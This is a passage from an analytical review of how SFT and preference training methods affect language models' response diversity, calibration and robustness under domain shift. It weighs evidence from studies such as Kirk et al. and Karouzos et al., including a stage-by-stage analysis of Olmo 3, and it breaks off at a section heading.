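To compare the two targets, take a pair of responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9 that the reference model produces equally often. Solving both formulas gives these probabilities for the response with the lower reward:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
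| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

With a forward penalty, the weaker response's probability falls roughly in proportion to β as β shrinks, instead of exponentially. At a β of 0.01, the response would still turn up about once in 21 samples, compared with once in 22,000 under the reverse penalty. Switching direction can therefore make a considerable difference at the same β, but the target still concentrates on one response as β shrinks. Xiao and colleagues reach a compatible result for a broader class of divergences, none of which removes the bias they describe. Some developers may have switched direction by accident, since GX-Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against a group of others, may have estimated forward KL when its designers meant to use reverse KL.

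When two responses have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their odds the same as in the reference model, whichever direction of KL penalty is used. This is normally the case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β does not change that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse by design, but it is a different kind of failure from majority amplification. The optimum drops wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions as in the reference model, so if nearly all of its correct answers follow one method, nearly all of the reference model's did too.

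Their experiment with equal rewards produced a more severe collapse than this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. The formula predicts that the original odds survive, so unless those odds were already extreme, something in the training process must have added to the collapse. One possibility is that small random leads grow, because a model that happens to produce more 1s is also rewarded more often for producing them.

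The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show that either direction of KL regularisation can have a target with several peaks if β is large enough. The version published at ICLR, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is worded more carefully, and its abstract claims only that common settings "tend to" concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

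### Typicality bias

Equal rewards would at least preserve the reference model's proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings will not be equal even for equally good responses, because people favour familiar text. They cite psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. To model this typicality bias, they assume that the reward is

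r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the weight that raters put on typicality. (The full version also has a noise term, which cancels out.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the second part into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the split becomes about 92/8. Unlike in the earlier 60/40 example, nobody has to think that the first joke is funnier. It only has to be more familiar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation would still produce mode collapse, since a perfect reward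 model would reproduce the raters' bias.

The paper estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, computed each response's likelihood under two base models, and fitted a regression to predict from the difference in likelihood which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in likelihood went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49.

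This is good evidence that raters preferred text that is likely under base models, but weaker evidence that they preferred it because it was typical. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and the clearer one may be more likely under a base model. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem and also did not control for correctness. In that test, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so that part provides little evidence about human psychology.

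There is a bigger problem with using these estimates in the formula. The regression used the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split hardly moves. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the exponent would be about 1.3 and the split would become 63/37. So the 92/8 example shows how the mechanism works, but the HelpSteer estimates do not imply an effect nearly that large except for very short answers. (The formula also assumes that one model supplies both the measure of typicality and the reference for the penalty, whereas the reference in RLHF is usually an SFT model.)

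### What the optimum leaves out

These results describe the end point of perfect optimisation, which real training may never reach. Xiao and colleagues mention stopping early as a simple way to limit the bias, which OpenAI appears to have used. They object that it cannot remove the bias entirely, because training is still moving towards a biased target. But how far training moves matters a great deal in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with two standard reinforcement learning methods and a learned reward model. The average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15. On creative prompts, the average number of distinct responses went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. A diversity score based on embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while the n-gram score EAD rose. The loss of diversity was modest at most,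 and far smaller than the near-unanimity that the formula can predict would require.

The runs with 1 and 2 suggest that the path training takes can also reduce variety in ways that the optimum does not capture. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied individual training updates instead of the end point and found, according to GX-Chen and colleagues' summary, that entropy falls when the responses a model already favours also earn above-average rewards.

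The formula predicts that a stronger KL penalty should keep the variety of the model's responses closer to the reference model's. This is easy to test, and Kirk and colleagues ran experiments on the penalty's effect. The formula makes no such prediction about cross-input diversity, because it treats every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a style that gets high rewards on one could spread to others. The formula doesn't predict robustness either, because two wordings of a question are separate prompts and nothing in the derivation requires their answers to agree.

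Nor do these results explain a loss of diversity during SFT, which has no reward to maximise. Like pretraining, SFT favours a model whose outputs are as varied as its training text. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this precise using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. They prove that

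| collision(model) − collision(examples) | ≤ √KL(examples ‖ model)

where "examples" means the whole population of responses that the training data came from. As the fit improves, the gap in diversity has to close. With limited data, SFT can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its target.

They tested this on four small models already trained as assistants, using human answers to three large social surveys. At the start, three of the four had typical collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as the human respondents'. After SFT on enough survey answers, all four were close to the human level. On programming problems, they measured the similarity of programs instead of exact matches. Some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

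These were varied examples written by many people. A developer's SFT data may be much narrower, especially if another AI assistant wrote it. A model that fits such data perfectly will be just as narrow.

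## Experiments that compare preference training with imitation

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need models that share a base model and a task and differ only in training method. Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of such models. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) and Perez and colleagues (2022) had already found that RLHF reduced variety, but only in specific settings and with a single measure of word overlap.

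### Imitation against RLHF on Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They also trained a reward model on about 64,000 pairs of summaries that human annotators had compared. They then ran RLHF on the SFT model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty of strength 0.05. They could therefore compare imitation alone with imitation followed by RLHF.

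The third system tested, best-of-16, has the SFT model write 16 summaries of a post and keeps the one with the highest reward. This uses human preferences without training the language model on them, so it helps to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

RLHF greatly reduced the per-input diversity of both wording and meaning, as measured by EAD and mean embedding distance over 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Logical diversity, as measured by the NLI score, hardly changed. The LLaMA scores appear only in charts, but Kirk and colleagues also trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of base models, and published exact figures. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

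| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Cross-input, SFT | Cross-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A model that wrote the same summary sixteen times would have an EAD of about 0.06, because only about one n-gram in sixteen would be distinct. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it gave nearly the same summary every time. OPT's NLI scores also clearly fell, though they can be negative and so are not on the same scale as the LLaMA scores. The LLaMA results alone are therefore not enough to conclude that RLHF leaves logical diversity intact.

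The cross-input effect was much weaker. On LLaMA, the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike than the SFT model's, by a few hundredths at most. Best-of-16 summaries were about as diverse as SFT summaries, or more so, in wording and meaning, so the use of a reward model cannot fully explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues believe this was the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes cross-input collapse. But the OPT results give little support for such a collapse, since the smallest model lost a good deal of cross-input diversity and the largest lost none. Summarisation is also a poor test of cross-input collapse, because summaries of 500 different posts have to be about different things. Requests for poems leave a model much more room to repeat the same style.

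### Instruction following and the KL penalty

In initial tests on another set of models, however, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. The models came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that had trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions with each method. The researchers suspect that their metrics, which suit responses of about a sentence, work badly on long ones, and they note that RLHF models tend to write longer responses.

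The null result may also have arisen because the SFT model was trained on responses from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had itself trained with RLHF. If those responses were already narrow, the SFT model would have learned the same narrowness that the experiment was meant to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserves diversity in instruction following, but it does mean that the best-known finding about RLHF and diversity comes from summarisation alone.

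Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA on the summarisation task with KL penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties reduced per-input diversity, contrary to what the formula for the optimum predicts, and generally made the summaries worse.

This suggests that the real runs ended some way from the optimum, and the paper doesn't explain why. A developer who wants more variety therefore cannot rely on raising β to get it.

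### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

The other half of the study tested robustness to a change of domain. The models were trained on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged their summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. The RLHF model beat the SFT model in both domains, and best-of-16 beat both models. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 75.8% on Reddit to 71.6% on news, where the annotators also agreed with one another less often. Since best-of-16 lost about as much as SFT, the drop probably comes from the SFT model that writes the candidate summaries.

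A small check against human raters makes RLHF's advantage on news less certain. On 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary above it 8% of the time. Human raters rated each model's summary above the reference 30% of the time. With so few articles, each human figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so RLHF may still be better.

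For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used three sets of instructions. The first came from the same process as the training data. The second, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public datasets. The third, Sequential Instructions, contains requests with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF beat SFT on all three. Performance fell by about the same amount for every model on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. On Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's.

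The ranking was similar for the OPT models. Kirk and colleagues trained them on part of the Reddit data, for example only posts shorter than 245 words or only posts from a forum about relationships, and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, RLHF again beat SFT on unfamiliar posts, and the average generalisation gap for RLHF shrank as the models grew. However, these tests were scored by another reward model, which may bias the results towards systems trained with a reward model.

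These results count against the claim that preference training makes models brittle in general. RLHF models scored higher than SFT models on every unfamiliar domain in the main experiments, and their generalisation gaps were mostly similar to those of SFT models and in one case clearly smaller. The experiments did not test whether preference training makes models brittle when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

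Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but the clearest evidence for the gain in generalisation and for the loss of diversity comes from different tasks. In summarisation, RLHF reduced diversity and left the generalisation gap about the same. In instruction following, it improved generalisation on the hardest test and had no measurable effect on diversity. They mention, but did not test, a hypothesis from Goldberg (2023) about why RLHF might generalise better. SFT trains a model to produce the example response even when this conflicts with what the model has already learned about the world, whereas RLHF only rewards or penalises responses the model produced itself.

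### Six training methods and three changes of domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, extended this comparison to newer models and more methods. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. Besides SFT, DPO and PPO they tested GRPO, which also optimises a learned reward, KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference in a single loss. One of their tasks repeats the move from Reddit posts to news articles. For Llama, with training data from Reddit only, the percentages of summaries that a GPT-5-nano judge preferred to the reference were:

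| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps between Reddit and news results that methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of responses, are "highly brittle under domain shift". The news results suggest a milder reading, since DPO, PPO and GRPO all scored between 58% and 60% there, at least about 22 points above SFT. DPO's gap is much larger than GRPO's because DPO scored much higher on Reddit. On these figures, a user who wants news summaries has no reason to prefer GRPO to DPO, and has good reason to avoid the SFT model even though its gap is smaller than DPO's.

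The negative gap for PPO is even less impressive, because PPO lowered the model's score on Reddit from 59.6% to 44.3%, below the base model's score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's known instability. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, PPO improved the summaries in both domains. Preference training also does not guarantee better transfer, since ORPO did no better than SFT on news.

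Adding relevant training data could help as much as using a preference method. SFT alone, trained on both news and Reddit posts, reached 57.3% on news, almost the same as DPO without any news data.

The second task moved from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks. The performance gaps between the two forums were close to zero, and DPO scored 61.5% on the cooking questions against 60.1% for SFT. Part of this stability came from a lenient judge. One DPO model, asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, much as an engineer might. When Karouzos and colleagues used a judge that penalised answers in the wrong style, the scores fell to 57.6% for DPO and 57.1% for SFT, so preference training made little difference under either judge.

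The third task trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. The score was the percentage of responses that an OpenAI moderation tool did not flag. Most methods barely taught the models to refuse even cybercrime requests, so there was little behaviour to transfer. After SFT on responses from a larger "teacher" model, Olmo 3 7B scored 95.6% on violence. Subsequent DPO lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO also lowered the cybercrime score from 99.8% to 74.5%, so it had weakened a learned behaviour in both domains rather than only failing to transfer it to a new one.

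Karouzos and colleagues used Kirk and colleagues' protocol to measure the diversity of Llama's summaries. Mean embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO, which supports the earlier finding with a newer base model and different preference methods. But diversity was only weakly related to transfer. ORPO reduced diversity without improving performance on news, while SFT on the mixed data improved it greatly and had a diversity score of 0.31.

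Diversity fell most in the version of the experiment that used the teacher's summaries of news articles as the preferred responses and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. Win rates on news rose to about 80%, and 10% of the data gave nearly the same improvement. Mean embedding distance fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO and the other methods that trained directly on the teacher's text. It stayed at 0.22 and 0.25 for PPO and GRPO, which learned from the teacher only through a reward model and trained on their own summaries.

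The student models also reproduced the teacher's stock phrasing. A sequence that opens with "The article discusses" appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, but in only 0.2% of human summaries. The source of the text a model learns to reproduce may therefore matter more for diversity than whether the method is called imitation or preference training. The judge did not mark summaries down for using this sequence, and win rates were highest where the summaries had become most alike.

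### Variety in tokens and variety in responses

A model can lose variety in its next-token probabilities, in its whole responses, or in both. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction, measured both kinds of variety after each step of a controlled training pipeline, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, in their study of Olmo 3, O'Mahony and colleagues attribute collapse in creative tasks to the reward-based step. The same distinction lay behind the dispute over text-davinci-003, which had varied next-token probabilities but wrote poems that one reader found monotonous.

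The evidence for sharpening at the token level is fairly consistent. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) proposed a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps as a model generates text. A model that always had four equally likely ways to continue would have a branching factor of 4. They found that training a model as an assistant cut its overall branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its previous value. At the start of a response, the factor could fall tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Over three steps, a factor of 12 gives 1,728 possible openings, while a factor of 1.2 gives fewer than two. This may be why so many assistant replies begin the same way.

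That comparison combines all the training stages. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) separates them, using the Llama base model and the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Uncertainty about the first token fell at every stage. Preference training therefore further sharpens the distribution after SFT has sharpened it, at least in this model family.

### Confidence and accuracy

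Sharper probabilities are a problem if they no longer match how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is distinct from diversity and robustness, but it is closely related to diversity. When a model samples its answer from four options, its confidence in an option is also the share of samples in which that option would appear. If training makes the model choose one option every time without making that option right more often, the model both loses per-input diversity and becomes overconfident.

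The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model answered 100 questions with 90% confidence each and got 70 right, its ECE would be 0.20.

The classic evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, although base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Newer open models show the same pattern.

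Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 0.131. Putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use added another 0.027. The damage varied greatly between models:

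| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

Both versions of a model get the same plain prompt, so the chat format cannot be the main cause. But an instruction-tuned model has been through SFT, preference training and often RLVR, so we cannot tell from these figures which stage caused the damage.

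*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method, because it trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data in three ways. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred response was the correct label and the rejected one was usually a random wrong label, so no human preferences were involved. On two of the datasets, the rejected response was an empty string.

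The formula for the optimum shows why the method could matter so much. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. SFT minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated. In the DPO pairs, "yes" beats "no" 70% of the time. With the β of 0.05 used in this experiment, a model with no initial leaning would reach odds of (70/30)²⁰, or about 23 million to one, in favour of "yes" if it trained to the optimum, although "yes" would still be right only 70% of the time. Real training moves in that direction but stops well short of the optimum.

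This mechanism would operate even if the raters were perfectly honest. Other parts of preference training may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Training a language model against such a reward model teaches it to sound confident.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports a much larger change, with DPO and RLVR increasing the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times in Mistral and Llama models. This count can exaggerate the harm, because a model that becomes more confident about everything will give more confident correct answers as well as more confident errors. A modest increase also gives a large multiple if there were very few confident errors to begin with. The ECE figures better measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

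Users rarely see these probabilities and are more likely to ask a model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by presenting each of the four options in turn as the model's answer and asking for a percentage. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the instruction-tuned versions in chat format. Three of every four answers presented are wrong, so a model that gives high confidence to any answer presented as its own will score very badly. Tian and colleagues (2023) had found that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their probabilities, so the result may depend on how the question is worded.

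A language model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. Calibration also improved, without any retraining.

Benchmark scoring can encourage overconfidence too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* explains, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

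Confidence is harder to measure in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because it can change as they reason. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared reasoning models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning model was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but after it finished, its confidence was the most useful of any model's for identifying reliable answers. The SFT model, which had learned to imitate a teacher's reasoning, tended to have similar confidence in its good and bad solutions.

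## One model family traced through its training stages

The experiments described so far mostly trained models on one task at a time, whereas a real assistant goes through every training stage on a broad mix of data. Developers seldom release the intermediate versions, but the Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's weights after each stage, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues took 13 of these versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, and looked for the stage at which diversity disappears. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on contested topics.

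### Three lines of training

All 13 versions come from one base model. The Think line produces reasoning models, and their SFT data is about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces models that answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both lines then go through DPO, on about 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct, and finish with the same kind of RLVR, which has no KL penalty. The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

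The table shows how each stage changed mean embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's score. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

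Instruct's SFT started from the SFT version of the Think model. It raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. The table shows this step as a loss of 38 points because it measures the change from the base model. DPO and RLVR then removed more diversity than Instruct's SFT had added.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Measured from the base model, Instruct's biggest loss still occurs at SFT on nine tasks, but at DPO on the other six: two sets of news summaries, two sets of mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and CRUXEval (a test of predicting what a short program will output). On TruthfulQA, Instruct lost 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO, while Think lost 66 at SFT and 13 at DPO. This may help explain why researchers disagree about which method is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada,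 Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu which found that SFT preserves diversity and DPO destroys it. The Instruct results on TruthfulQA fit that finding, but the Think results contradict it.

The loss of diversity at DPO came with a large gain in quality on CNN/DailyMail but none on algebra problems. After SFT, Instruct's summaries beat the reference summary only 20% of the time, which was worse than the base model. DPO raised this to 95%, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075. On algebra problems, accuracy fell from 56% to 51%, and even the correct solutions became more alike.

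### Removing errors and narrowing the correct answers

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, and losing that part is not a problem. To separate it from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in embedding distance across all answers with the drop across correct answers only. If the two drops are equal, the model has narrowed the range of its correct answers. If the distance drops only when wrong answers are included, the lost variety came from errors.

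On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, Instruct's distance fell by 0.195 over all answers and by 0.178 over correct ones, so 91% of the loss remains after the errors are gone. The same subtraction for the other tasks gives these shares, shown next to the ones that Karouzos and colleagues report:

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share from narrowing | Share in the paper |
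|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the figures roughly agree, except those for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. There, simple subtraction attributes 62% of Instruct's loss to narrowing and 38% to the removal of errors. The paper may have swapped the two percentages. The larger figure for narrowing is supported by the structural distance between correct MBPP programs, which fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

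The results for IFEval and HumanEval differ partly because the two benchmarks define correctness differently. IFEval checks only the form of a response, so correct responses can differ in everything else, and a response that breaks a word limit may be no more unusual than one that keeps to it. Removing the incorrect responses therefore hardly changes the diversity score. In HumanEval, all correct programs for a given problem must do the same thing, so removing the incorrect ones removes most of the variety.

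The HumanEval figure is also the least reliable. The paper gives the base model's success rate as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. If the lower figure is right, the base model solved at most 23 of the 164 problems in sixteen attempts at each, and the comparison depends on the few it solved twice. In addition, an average of 30% of the text of a HumanEval problem consists of 13-word runs that also occur in Instruct's SFT data, so some of the sameness may come from memorised solutions.

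### Repeated attempts and majority votes

Narrowing among correct answers can matter for majority voting, even if the user wants only one answer. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, about the same as a single answer from Instruct. Voting added 8 percentage points for Instruct and 0.4 for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's tiny gain from voting to its answers being nearly identical, but Think had little room to improve because it already got 93% right on the first attempt. A fairer comparison uses models with equal accuracy. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

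However, voting helps when a model often gets a problem wrong but makes varied mistakes, so that the right answer is still the most common one. A vote will nearly always succeed if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and never repeats a wrong one, but will always fail if the model makes the same mistake every time. The benefit does not depend directly on how varied the correct answers are, and embedding distance is only a rough guide to it. On CRUXEval, voting raised Instruct's accuracy from 18% to 21% and the base model's from 16% to 36%, which fits the idea that narrow models gain less. But the Think model without reasoning gained over 16 points, although its answers there were almost as alike as Instruct's.

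The pass@k results are also mixed. On MBPP, Instruct solved 38% of problems in one attempt and the base model solved 24%, but with 16 attempts the base model was slightly ahead, at 54.0% against 53.2%. On HumanEval, the base model never caught up. Think solved more HumanEval problems than Instruct in one attempt (88% against 81%) but slightly fewer in 16 (96% against 98%).

### Better stories that are more alike

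Stories can't be scored for correctness or decided by voting. On WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas from Reddit, the base model's 16 stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, the highest on any task, while Think and Instruct both ended at 2.6. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09 for both lines, and the judge preferred their answers over 90% of the time.

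The quality gain is probably real, but the base model is a weak baseline, since its low EAD score on stories suggests that many of them repeat phrases over and over. The judge also sees only two stories at a time, so it cannot mark a model down for writing similar stories.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

Most of the RL-Zero models barely changed from the base model. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with the base model's 56%, and their stories won about half of comparisons with the base model's. Models that change this little will naturally keep their diversity, so RL-Zero's 93% is not a strong argument for skipping SFT and DPO.

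One RL-Zero model, from the later Olmo 3.1 release, was trained for longer on code rewards. Its success rate on HumanEval reached about 66%, and the embedding distance between its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model on a task without making its answers more alike overall. The correct programs alone did become more alike, with their distance falling from 0.12 to 0.07.

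Karouzos and colleagues also compared types of reward and report that the model rewarded for following format instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity, the one rewarded for code retained 88%, and the one rewarded for mathematics fell in between. They infer that more specific rewards remove more diversity, because a program either passes its tests or fails, while a mathematics problem can be solved in several ways.

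This ranking depends heavily on CRUXEval, where the distance for the format-trained model was 0.49, twice the base model's. Without that task, the model trained with format rewards retained 93% of the base model's diversity, the mathematics model 95% and the code model 89%. The general-reward model retained 87% over all 15 tasks, even less than the code model. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, TruthfulQA and code, the first model trained with code rewards retained 85%, while the Olmo 3.1 version retained 94%. With only one or two training runs for each reward, the differences are too small to support a general rule about how the type of reward affects diversity.

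### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse is "determined during training by data composition". They infer this from Think and Instruct, which went through the same three methods with different data and lost their diversity at different stages. They recommend that developers who value diversity collect SFT examples from many models instead of one or two.

DPO affected the two lines very differently, removing about a tenth of the diversity that Think still had and over a third of what Instruct had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that DPO has little left to separate when a model's responses are already similar. But the two lines also used different DPO pairs. Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT, so the data may also explain some of the difference.

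The claim that data matters more than method is harder to defend. Think and Instruct used the same methods in the same order, so comparing them cannot show how much a change of method would matter. RL-Zero used a different method, but it also had far less training of other kinds and ended up much less capable. Instruct's SFT also started from the end of Think's SFT, so Instruct continued from a model already trained on narrow data and is not a separate run on broader data. Its recovery shows that more SFT on other data can restore some variety to a collapsed model, but not how much variety the base model would have kept if it had been trained directly on the broader data.

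The Instruct and Think data differ in more than breadth. The Instruct examples contain no reasoning, include requests to call software functions, and come from different teachers. Any of these differences could account for part of the recovery. Instruct also finished with slightly less diversity than Think, so the end points don't favour broad data. Karouzos and colleagues say in their discussion that data affects when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but not the level it finally reaches.

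A proper test would train copies of one base model on either narrow or broad SFT data, then give each copy either DPO or no preference training. Several runs of each combination would let researchers separate the effect of the data from that of the method. The Olmo 3 results come from one model family at one size, with one published run per stage. They are good evidence that the same recipe can collapse diversity at different points, but only weak evidence of why. In the earlier summarisation experiments, models that copied a teacher's text directly became much narrower than models that learned from it through a reward, which suggests that data and method act together.

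### Reasoning and the chat format

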